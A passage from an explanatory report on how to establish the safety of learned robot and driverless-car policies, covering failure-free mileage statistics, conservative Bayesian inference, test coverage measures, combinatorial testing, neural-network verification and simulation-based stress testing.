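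Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways to shorten the testing. One was a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extends the curve to predict the rate after the latest fix. For one experimental program, the curve reached the target failure rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would have required running the program for about 340,000 years.

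The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, the vote fails on about three in a trillion. But separate teams can make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict.

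Testing can't easily rule out such shared errors. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million. An engineer could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If the engineer then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold. The same worry applies to a robot with two neural networks that check each other, since networks trained on similar images may well misread the same image.

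Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a clean record should change an assessor's mind. A simple case shows why the answer is often "very little". If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees t hours without failure, the chance of s more clean hours is

t / (t + s)

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and are almost no evidence that the system will run for a billion. Strigini, whom Jones quotes, recalls the example he and Littlewood used of commercial aviation, where the claimed accident probability was 10⁻⁹ per hour. Flying before certification added almost nothing to people's existing confidence in that claim. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that the other evidence justified such confidence.

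These arguments apply fully only to extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable when its failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit in the household example. They also assume that testers can rarely afford more than ten units. A company with 10,000 robots in service can gather enough operating hours to test that limit in about two years, though it would do so in its customers' homes. The 1993 conclusion is therefore less absolute for mass-produced machines.

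### Starting from a belief

A count of failure-free miles leaves out what the maker already knows about the car's safety. Companies design cars carefully, test their parts and add safeguards before putting them on the road, and a fair assessment should give some credit for that. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor can use this evidence before the test to set a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update it with the results.

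The hard part is stating the prior. An assessor might be 80% confident that a failure rate is below some limit, but Bayesian calculations normally need a probability for every possible rate. People often use a convenient curve to supply those probabilities. When a test produces no failures, the data can't correct a badly chosen curve, and the answer may be dangerously optimistic.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only a partial belief. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that the cars meet an engineering goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, 100 times better than human drivers. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. Infinitely many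 priors fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim after the test.

For a clean record, the worst case has just two points. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, so that the good cars are only just good enough. It puts the other 10% at the human rate, where bad cars are hardest to tell from good ones by driving them. Write ε for the goal and p for the human rate. The odds that the cars are safe start at 9 to 1, and n miles without a death raise them to about

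9 × e^((p − ε)n)

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

The requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million, but it rises with a weak prior. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90% prior confidence, and the other figures in the table come from the same formula.

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Miles without a death |
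|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Most of the final confidence in the 90% case comes from the prior. The 69 million miles only about double the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who started out 95% confident would need no driving to reach the same confidence.

The method uses priors that limit the failure rate to two exact values, but only to find how bad the answer could be. An assessor need not believe such priors, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) itself calls them degenerate. As the assessor justifies a fuller prior, the result moves towards that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

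The saving also depends on there being no deaths. After one death, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles in total, while the simple count requires 435 million. The worst case is now that good cars almost never kill anyone, so a death is very strong evidence that the cars being tested are not good ones. The partial belief also can never support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however far the cars drive.

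### Where the 90% would come from

In the household example, the same method cuts the trial from 750 days to about 189 if the maker is 90% confident, before the trial starts, that its robot has fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. To get that confidence from testing alone, the maker would need about 2.3 billion failure-free hours, far more than the 30 million it was trying to avoid.

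The confidence therefore has to come from other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many proved free of safety faults after long use. This approach suits nuclear protection systems better, for which researchers developed earlier versions of the method, because engineers can check their design against precise requirements. Learned household policies have no comparable history, and a high success rate at folding towels does not justify 90% confidence that a robot will have fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours.

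Failure-free simulation can strengthen a prior, but only as far as the assessor trusts the simulator. Zhao and colleagues put more weight on a separate safety subsystem that doesn't rely on learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify a simple subsystem by conventional methods, and the prior then rests on the subsystem rather than on the policy. That prior covers only the hazards the subsystem can prevent. A force limiter might stop a household robot from hitting someone hard, but it would not stop the robot from leaving a hob on.

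Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to justify priors strong enough for driverless cars. Strigini similarly says in Jones's post that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Conservative inference prevents a maker from hiding optimistic assumptions in the mathematics, but it can't supply the missing evidence about a learned policy.

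Zhao and colleagues' method is more useful for modest claims. For a vehicle on a farm or a closed industrial site, a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles might be enough. If engineers are already 90% confident that the vehicle meets a goal ten times stricter, the method requires fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles and the simple count about 3,000, both of which are practical to drive.

A maker can also release vehicles in stages, an approach that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls "confidence bootstrapping". At each stage, the company has to justify only a limited period of future operation, and safe operation during that period supports the next stage. This keeps the number of people exposed small while confidence is low. The first stage still requires some prior confidence.

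### What every figure assumes

All these totals, with or without a prior, assume that the system doesn't change. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated that it would take 30 billion miles of testing to show that a car is a thousand times safer than human drivers. That figure is 1/p, and 95% confidence takes about 3/p, or 90 billion miles. They argue that changing a single line of the planning software means starting the count again. That is probably too strict for a small change, but the maker needs evidence that the new version is no worse before counting the old miles.

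A robot that remembers what it has encountered can break the assumption even if its software is never updated. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the mathematics applies directly only when each output depends on the current input alone. It can also cover software that resets to a known state between uses, as some protection systems in nuclear plants do. A household robot that builds up a memory of its home never resets this way, so its thousandth hour of operation may not be comparable with its first.

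Ladkin and Littlewood also require future inputs to follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, and they show why a similar distribution isn't enough. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, which may never appear in records of normal use. If a new customer's equipment sends that combination now and then, the software will fail repeatedly, despite a long failure-free record and nearly identical inputs.

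Sometimes even the developers don't know which conditions matter. In another of their cases, a developer assured the assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. For the household robot's maker, the obvious risk is that its first 10,000 customers differ from later ones. If few of them have toddlers, 750 days without a failure are poor evidence about homes with toddlers. Easy conditions can also inflate the amount of failure-free operation, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a company can collect miles on empty roads.

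The formula also treats each hour or mile as an independent trial. But 10,000 robots running the same software share its faults. If the policy mistakes a Christmas decoration for laundry, many robots may fail in the same week, after eleven months without a failure. The fleet's 14.6 million hours a year are then much weaker evidence than the same number of independent hours would be. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies worst-case reasoning to the statistical model as well as the prior, so that an assessor who doubts independence can still make a conservative claim.

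Finally, someone must notice and report every failure. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes involving human drivers go unreported. A household robot may drop a knife when nobody is there to see it, and an owner who learns of it may not bother to report it. If the maker learns of only half the dangerous failures, 750 days without a report support a limit of one such failure in five million hours instead of one in ten million. This is one reason a maker needs logs from the robot as well as customers' complaints.

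Real robots rarely meet all these conditions, but Strigini defends the totals as a check on ambitious claims. If a record is too short to support a claim even assuming that the system, the roads and the drivers' habits all stay fixed, the maker can't justify the claim by pointing out that they changed.

### Counting takeovers instead

Human takeovers are far more common than serious accidents, so counting them is a tempting alternative to the long wait for evidence about accident rates. During road tests, a safety driver takes control of the car when something seems wrong. Developers call this a disengagement, and California publishes the companies' reports. Takeovers per mile have tended to fall as the technology improves. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports and found that such models, when corrected for past errors, could help a company plan its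 testing.

They do not recommend using the forecasts to decide whether a car is safe, because the takeover rate depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver may intervene when nothing is wrong, or because the ride is uncomfortable, while a distracted one may miss a real danger that passes without a crash. As the car improves, its driver may trust it more and pay less attention, and the takeover rate would then fall faster than the danger does. A company under pressure to report a low rate also has a reason to discourage cautious interventions.

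The interventions that disappear may also have little to do with the rare failures that kill people. Suppose drivers intervene 1,000 times in a million miles, and five of those interventions prevent a serious crash. The company could eliminate 900 harmless interventions, cutting the rate by 90%, without fixing any of the five dangerous situations. Likewise, the drop in interventions at Weave's laundry is good evidence that the robot folds better, but it tells us hardly anything about how often the robot might hurt someone.

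Even a trend in genuinely dangerous events can mislead. Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out that although updates may improve the car on average, the latest version may be much worse than the one before, and a model fitted to earlier versions would keep predicting progress until the next failure. Engineers learn more from takeovers by studying each one individually. They can replay the recording, work out what the car would have done without the driver, and fix the fault if the car would have crashed.

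## Can tests cover what a robot's sensors may receive?

Robots accumulate operating hours too slowly to prove a very low rate of serious failures. Their makers would need far fewer hours if a modest set of tests could represent everything a robot will meet. Software engineers have long used measures of test coverage to judge how thorough a set of tests is. Each measure needs a list of things to count, and such a list is hard to write for camera images.

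### The number of possible inputs

Many vision networks take in colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels. The number of possible images is

256^(150,528) ≈ 10^(362,507)

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Testers can shrink the problem by describing each scene with a few factors, such as the lighting, the floor and the distance to the nearest person. But 20 factors with ten settings each still give 10²⁰ combinations. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) tested a camera-based network that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway, and each simulated run took about three minutes. At that speed, a million simulators would need about 570 million years to run 10²⁰ tests.

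### Counting code

The oldest coverage measures count parts of the program. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. Decision coverage is the share of its yes-or-no decisions that have come out both ways.

*Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of a robot that hands parts to a person assembling a table. The robot's control program had 209 statements, including a decision about when to let go. The robot should release the part only if the person is looking at it, has a hand close to it and is already holding it.

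Suppose the programmer forgot to check whether the person is holding the part. One test in which all three conditions are true and another in which the person looks away would cover both outcomes of the decision, and the faulty program would pass both. Aviation uses a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own:

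| Looking | Hand close | Holding | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | release |
| no | yes | yes | keep hold |
| yes | no | yes | keep hold |
| yes | yes | no | keep hold |

The faulty program drops the part in the last test. For a decision with n conditions, n + 1 tests are usually enough, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. Life-critical aviation software must meet this criterion, according to *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Kuhn, 2021). Verification accounts for about 88% of the cost of such software.

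These measures are useful when programmers have written the logic as explicit decisions. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and it runs the same statements for almost any image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the networks tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code. Kuhn concludes that MC/DC cannot be used for neural networks. MC/DC remains useful for the ordinary software around them, such as the rule for releasing a part.

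### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit in the network that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the sum into an output. Neuron coverage is

(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons)

The single inputs that ran all the code covered less than 10% of the neurons, but that figure depends on the threshold, the activation value a neuron must exceed to count as covered. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which the same test covers 67% of the neurons with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

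DeepXplore, a tool by Pei and colleagues, takes several networks trained for the same job and an image for which they give the same output. It calculates how small changes to the image would affect each network, then alters the image step by step to make one network's output differ from the others' and to activate neurons that no test has activated yet. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks, on average one per second on an ordinary laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guard rail, when the image was slightly darker.

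Pei and colleagues also describe a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. It might mistake a clown for a car because of the red nose, and ordinary tests would probably miss this because few photographs show clowns. Neuron coverage could miss it too, because a red car would activate the neuron for "red", an ordinary face would activate the one for "nose", and the tester would count both neurons as covered without trying them together. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding further failures after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

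Other researchers doubted that coverage explained DeepXplore's success. Many tests in this field are adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes that make a network err. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures count, but very few natural images. They concluded that researchers had probably found the faults by searching for adversarial examples rather than by achieving high coverage.

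Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this more directly. They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples so that the images would also activate more neurons, and produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which steer cars. They then compared coverage with the number of errors found. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Images also tended to become less natural as coverage rose, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results. A tester who pursued neuron coverage could therefore get less realistic tests that found fewer errors.

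That study counted only adversarial errors as faults, so neuron coverage might still help to find other kinds. More fundamentally, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high coverage shows only that the tests exercised features the network learned in training. If the training images contained no crawling babies, the network may have no neuron that responds to them, and a test set without babies could still score 100%.

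Some later measures divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections, and others compare test inputs with the training data. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts the idea behind MC/DC by considering how features in one layer affect those in the next. NLC, a measure from 2023, uses the spread of the neurons' outputs and the correlations between them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026) that NLC lacks some basic properties of a coverage measure.

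For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the score falls even though more tests have been run. NLC's designers dealt with this by ignoring tests that do not raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled one set of images, the score varied by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

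Kim and colleagues add that researchers still lack a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks, so they can't easily establish which measure is best. One promising alternative, input distribution coverage, is based on the test inputs rather than the neurons. It compresses images into a short list of learned features and counts the combinations of features that the tests include. According to Kim and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with finding faults.

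For robots, *VLAMotor* (2026) uses trajectory coverage, which concerns the robot's movements. Its tool generated 1,200 tests for three vision-language-action models, and the models failed 1,108 of them. Compared with an earlier tool, it improved trajectory coverage by about 19% and failure detection by about 7%. The tools also differ in other ways, so the higher coverage may not be why it detected more failures.

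### Counting combinations

NIST has developed a measure that doesn't depend on the inside of the program. The tester lists factors and their settings, then counts how many combinations of settings the tests include. Kuhn gives an example with four on/off factors and four tests. Suppose they describe a warehouse robot:

| Wet floor | Dim light | Person nearby | Carrying a load |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
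| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes |

The six pairs of factors have four combinations each, for a total of 24, and the tests include 19 of them, or 79%. The list of missing combinations is more useful than the percentage because it shows the tester what to try next, such as a person on a wet floor.

The same method can help testers choose a test set from the start. Ten factors with five settings each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. But the factors form only 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of settings, which makes 1,125 pairwise combinations in total, and every test covers 45 of these. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives a set of 38 tests that covers every pairwise combination for twelve such factors. Dropping two factors leaves the remaining pairs covered, so 38 tests are also enough for ten.

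Running only 38 tests saves a great deal of work, but it leaves most combinations of three or more settings untested. Each test contains 120 combinations of three settings, so 38 tests can cover at most 4,560 of the 15,000 that exist.

| Settings combined | Number of combinations | Most that 38 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 100% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 30% |
| 4 | 131,250 | 6% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.0004% |

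A household robot might pass tests with a glass object in low sun, a glass object near a child, and a child in low sun without having been tested with all three together. Kuhn cites a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a failure that involves two conditions. In another case, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of rain, the car's angle and the direction of the sun. Pairwise tests could easily leave out that combination of three conditions.

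NIST has evidence that most failures in ordinary software are caused by combinations of only a few parameter values. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that in one web server, a single value caused about 40% of the failures and two values together caused another 30%. Combinations of three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST (2016) reported that no failure it or other researchers had found involved more than six parameters. NIST argues that if every failure involves at most t parameters, testing every combination of values for any t parameters is in some sense equivalent to testing everything.

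It is less clear that this applies to a learned policy, and Kuhn's slides list it as an open research question for autonomous systems. A web server that rejects file names over a certain length will usually handle all longer names the same way, so one long name can represent the rest. A robot may not handle all dim light the same way. It may cope with one dim lamp but not with another that casts a shadow across the table. Testers can also combine only the factors they have thought to list.

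The number of tests also grows quickly when they must cover larger combinations. For seven factors with five settings each, Colbourn and colleagues use 180 tests to cover every combination of three settings and 910 to cover every combination of four. For ten factors with six settings each, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 3,713 tests for every combination of four. At five minutes per physical trial, those would take about 309 hours. If a robot succeeds only some of the time, one trial per arrangement gives little information about how reliable it is, and 20 trials each would take more than 6,000 hours.

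Even test sets for expensive conventional systems have gaps. NIST measured a test set for spacecraft control that covered 94% of pairs of variable values but only 54% of combinations of five.

The method may also help to predict distribution shift. Kuhn describes two sets of satellite images for training networks to recognise aircraft, one with 21,151 images from Southern California and one with 10,849 from Northern California. A network trained on the southern set did worse on the northern one, but a network trained on the northern set showed no such drop on the southern one. The researchers described each image by 12 features with three ranges each. Of the pairs of feature ranges in the northern images, 12% never appeared in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern ones. The northern set was more varied in this respect, despite being smaller,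 which might explain the result. This is only one example, though, and a maker could calculate such a figure for a customer's home only after collecting images there.

### Counting situations

Makers can apply the same counting to situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, or to the conditions in the operational design domain. Araiza-Illan and colleagues describe one such measure, situation coverage, which counts combinations of events outside the robot. A regulator or customer will find these measures easier to understand than neuron coverage, because an untested situation can be described without reference to the software.

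The list of situations can still have gaps. He and Schumann examined the training data for their runway network. In each run, the aircraft started from one of several positions at one end of the runway and drove down it. The data covered normal operation well but included no runs where the aircraft entered halfway along. A tester who drew the list of situations from that data would miss the same case.

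The exact limits of the domain are also hard to define. Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Test Validators for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, note that standards and specifications often describe these limits in words, but rarely with enough precision for a computer to sort tests. They warn that some tests pass or fail regardless of how good the system is. A driverless car can't fail a collision test if there is nothing nearby to hit, and a failure at a speed outside its domain isn't evidence of how it performs at the speeds it was designed for.

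Easy tests can make a poor result look good. Suppose a car fails 20 of 1,000 simulated situations, a rate of 2%. If 600 of the situations contained nothing the car could hit, all 20 failures came from the other 400, a rate of 5%. Jodat and colleagues built filters that learn from earlier results which tests are uninformative. When high confidence was required, the filters averaged 89% accuracy across systems in aerospace, networking and driving. Such filters can remove uninformative tests, but they can't add situations that nobody has listed.

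A coverage percentage that counts every situation equally also doesn't measure how much danger remains. If a tester has covered 95% of the situations on a list, the other 5% may hardly ever occur or may account for most of the danger. To find out which, the tester would need to know how often each situation arises and how much harm a failure could do.

### Proving instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region without trying each one. The best-known example for neural networks involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its large table of advice into 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds) and scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

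In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a program called Reluplex that can prove statements about such networks. They used it to prove that, within stated input ranges, one of the 45 networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex can also disprove a statement by finding an input that violates it.

The proof works because each neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Once the program fixes which of these two cases applies to every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can check whether any input breaks the rule. Each network has 300 such neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Restricting the proof to a limited range of inputs also helps,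 because many neurons can then be in only one of the two cases.

The rule is also easy to write down when there are few inputs. "Near and approaching from the left" can be written as a range of distances and a range of angles, whereas "a child is within reach of the arm" has no comparable definition in pixels. An engineer could use another network to recognise the child, but then the proof would depend on that network being right.

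Proofs about camera images therefore usually cover something narrower: that small changes to a particular image will not change the output. Suppose a proof allows every value in a 224 by 224 image to rise or fall by one level. It then covers about

3^(150,528) ≈ 10^(71,820)

images, far more than anyone could test. But a person would see the same photograph in all of them. Moving the camera by a centimetre can change many values by more than one level, and the proof would no longer apply.

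Sydney Katz and colleagues found a way to cover larger changes for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They trained a second network to produce small runway images from the aircraft's position and a few other numbers, then analysed the two networks together, which brought the number of inputs back down. The guarantee covers only images that the second network can produce, so it may not cover images with an unusual shadow or a puddle.

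Policies for general-purpose robots are much larger than an ACAS Xu network, which has about 13,000 parameters. Most recent vision-language-action models have billions. Le Goues and colleagues report that existing methods for analysing the inside of learned components do not scale well to whole robot systems. Better solvers may help, but engineers would still need to define the unsafe scenes precisely. For now, proof is more practical for simple parts of the robot, such as the rule for releasing an object. Even there, proving that the robot lets go only when its sensors indicate that the person has a firm grip does not prove that the sensors are correct.

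### Real scenes are a small part of image space

Nearly all of the 10^(362,507) possible images are noise, so that is arguably the wrong number to worry about. If 10,000 household robots each recorded 30 images a second for four hours a day, they would collect about 16 trillion images in ten years, a tiny fraction of the number possible. Most would also look almost the same as the one before.

Policies also generalise between scenes, or they would fail whenever a cup moved by a millimetre. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 worked in homes that were not in its training data. Some further support comes from Kim and colleagues, who grouped a standard set of test images by similarity and found that 40 well-chosen images could represent the variety of the whole set by that measure.

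Testers can estimate how often a robot folds a towel correctly without covering every possible image. If they test it on 1,000 scenes picked at random from those it will meet in use, the estimate's margin of error is about three percentage points, whether the camera has a thousand pixels or a million.

This is a good reply to the claim that testing is hopeless because no one can test every image. However, it requires a random sample of the scenes the robot will encounter, and a maker cannot sample the homes of customers it does not have yet. The sample would also have to be enormous to measure very rare failures. Generalisation helps only if the policy behaves similarly in scenes that look similar to people. The darkened road image and the tests with moved cameras show that it sometimes does not.

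### Rare situations that add up

The objection is weakest where real scenes include many kinds of unusual situations. A delivery robot may meet a person in a dinosaur costume, a mattress across the pavement or a dog tied to a moving scooter. Each is very rare, but there are so many kinds that a robot may often meet one. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of driverless cars, argues that with such a heavy tail of rare situations, developers can keep fixing the surprises they find without improving safety much.

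Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours. If ten kinds of situation cause all the mistakes, and each occurs once in 10,000 hours, the maker will almost certainly see all ten in 100,000 hours of testing and can fix them. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million hours, the maker will see only about 100 of them in the same testing time, and fixing those reduces the failure rate by just 0.1%. If the maker fixed each kind the first time it appeared, halving the rate would take about 69 million hours.

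The two robots would look equally dangerous at first, but their records would soon differ. The first would keep making the same mistakes until someone fixed them, while almost every mistake by the second would be new. Statisticians have a simple estimate for this:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (all surprises seen)

If a maker has recorded 100 surprises and 97 were of kinds seen only once, about 97% of the next surprises will probably be of new kinds. This gives the maker some idea of how much its tests have missed, although the estimate depends on how finely it divides surprises into kinds.

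In the example, each fix covers only one kind of situation, which may be too pessimistic for a learned policy. Training a robot to avoid a person in a dinosaur costume might also help with people dressed as bears or ghosts. If each fix covered 500 kinds, with no overlap, the 100 fixes would halve the failure rate. Koopman's argument is therefore weaker if fixes generalise widely. A maker can test for this by keeping some surprises out of the training data and checking whether the improved policy handles them.

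### Deciding what counts as correct

Even with a perfect list of situations, someone has to decide whether the robot did the right thing in each. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, software testing normally requires an expected output for every test, known as a test oracle. The expected output is easy to specify for a calculator, but a robot asked to clear a table can take many acceptable routes, and whether a route passes too close to a person may depend on how that person is moving.

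Araiza-Illan and colleagues turned some of their robot's requirements into automatic checks, such as the rule that the gripper must not close when a person is too near. Engineers have to decide what distance counts as too near. A simulator already has everyone's position and can calculate the distance, but in a real kitchen engineers also have to measure it.

DeepXplore avoids labelling every image by treating disagreement between networks as a sign of error. But two steering networks may choose slightly different angles and both be right. They may also make the same mistake, which this method would not detect.

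Other researchers are using AI to judge robot tests. *VISOR* (2026) uses a vision-language model as an oracle, and *MANGO* (2026) uses several AI agents to generate oracles for vision-language-action models. Automatic judges would make it much cheaper to score thousands of tests, but their mistakes would limit how low a failure rate the tests could establish. If a judge consistently misses certain collisions, running more tests will not reveal them.

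*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applies a method in which the tester specifies how the results of two tests should be related, rather than the expected output of each. For example, if someone dims the lights slightly, the robot should still reach for the same cup. This can reveal a policy that is too sensitive to lighting, but not a mistake that the robot makes in both tests, such as reaching through the space where a child is standing.

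## Can simulation and targeted search find the failures that ordinary tests miss?

A simulator lets a maker stage dangerous situations without hurting anyone and run many copies of a robot at once. But if a household robot fails dangerously once in ten million hours, a simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time still needs 10,000 hours, on average, to produce one such failure. Engineers therefore steer the simulation towards situations where the robot is more likely to fail. Some of these methods find failures without estimating how often they would happen in normal use. That estimate also requires knowing how common each situation is.

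### Learning to make the robot fail

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that score higher. In this method, the program controls the robot's surroundings. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes the method's goal as finding the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

Suppose engineers are using a simulation to test a delivery robot on a pavement. At each step, a program chooses how a pedestrian moves and how much error to add to the robot's sensor readings. The program loses points for each choice, and more for unlikely ones. If a run ends without a collision, it loses many more points, though fewer for a near miss than for a wide one. Over thousands of runs, the program learns to cause a collision through the most likely events it can find.

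The usual penalty for each event is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A collision that requires five independent disturbances, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of one in 100,000 and a total penalty of 11.5. A collision that requires one large disturbance with a probability of one in ten million has a penalty of 16.1, so the program selects the five small disturbances. Random simulation would need 100,000 runs, on average, to produce those five disturbances once.

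The engineers get a failure they can replay and fix, but no failure rate. Thousands of other sequences might end in collisions, each less likely than the one found but together more likely. The program may also return a collision that the robot could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian running into it while it stands still. The engineers then have to change the scoring.

### Testing where success turns into failure

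Boundary search looks for the conditions at which a robot starts to fail. In the simplest case, the outcome depends on one number, such as how far away a person is when they come into view. If the robot stops in time at a long distance but not at a short one, engineers can test the midpoint, discard the half of the range that can't contain the boundary, and repeat. Ten tests are enough to find the boundary among 1,000 distances.

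In practice, the boundary between success and failure depends on several settings and partly on chance. To find it, engineers fit a fast, approximate model to some early results, use it to predict where the robot would succeed about half the time, and run the slow simulator there. Testing conditions where the robot would almost always fail or almost always succeed would add little, because the model already predicts those outcomes.

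ROBOGATE applies a simple version of this to a robot arm that picks up and places objects in simulation. Kim varied eight settings, including the object's weight, size and friction. In 10,000 tests spread evenly across these settings, the arm succeeded 33.3% of the time. The program then divided the range of each continuous setting into ten parts, kept the parts where the arm had succeeded 30–70% of the time, and ran another 10,000 tests there. These focused tests produced fewer failures than the first 10,000 (3,615 against 6,668), but they were meant to locate the boundary between success and failure.

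From the results, Kim derived the friction coefficient μ at which the arm has an even chance of success with an object of m kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The equation gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier one. An engineer could use such an equation to choose a gripper surface or set a weight limit.

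The focused tests improved predictions only modestly. Given one failed test and one successful test, a model fitted to the evenly spread tests gave the failed one a higher risk 75.4% of the time, and adding the focused tests raised this to 78.0%. Kim also reports 75.4% for 20,000 evenly spread tests, which would mean that doubling the number of tests helped only when the added tests were well placed.

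A scripted controller moved the arm in all these tests, so they don't show whether the search works for learned policies. For those, Kim ran seven vision-language-action models on 68 fixed scenarios instead of searching, and every model failed all 68. A search for the boundary between success and failure needs examples of both, and these runs produced no successes.

### Leaving out impossible tests

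A search can also waste tests on positions that the robot cannot reach. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye. The needle must always pass through a fixed entry point, which rules out most combinations of motor positions. The researchers described each starting position by two angles and a depth, and calculated in advance which combinations the robot could reach.

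Every test they proposed this way was feasible, compared with 4.79% when they picked ordinary x, y and z positions for the needle's tip and 24.51% when they used a statistical compression of the motor commands. The new method saved little time, though, because the computer could reject an impossible position before simulating it. Producing 18,412 feasible tests took about 2 seconds with the new method and 12 seconds with x, y and z positions.

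Jiang and colleagues sorted failures by the path the needle took before the first violation of a safety rule. They also divided the feasible positions into 5,075 cells to measure coverage.

| How the tests were chosen | Tests | Cells covered | Failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random x, y, z positions | 18,412 | 51% | 943 | 1 |
| Random feasible angles and depths | 18,412 | 52% | 624 | 6 |
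| One feasible position per cell | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 |
| Evolutionary search of feasible positions | 18,412 | 12% | 16,477 | 7 |

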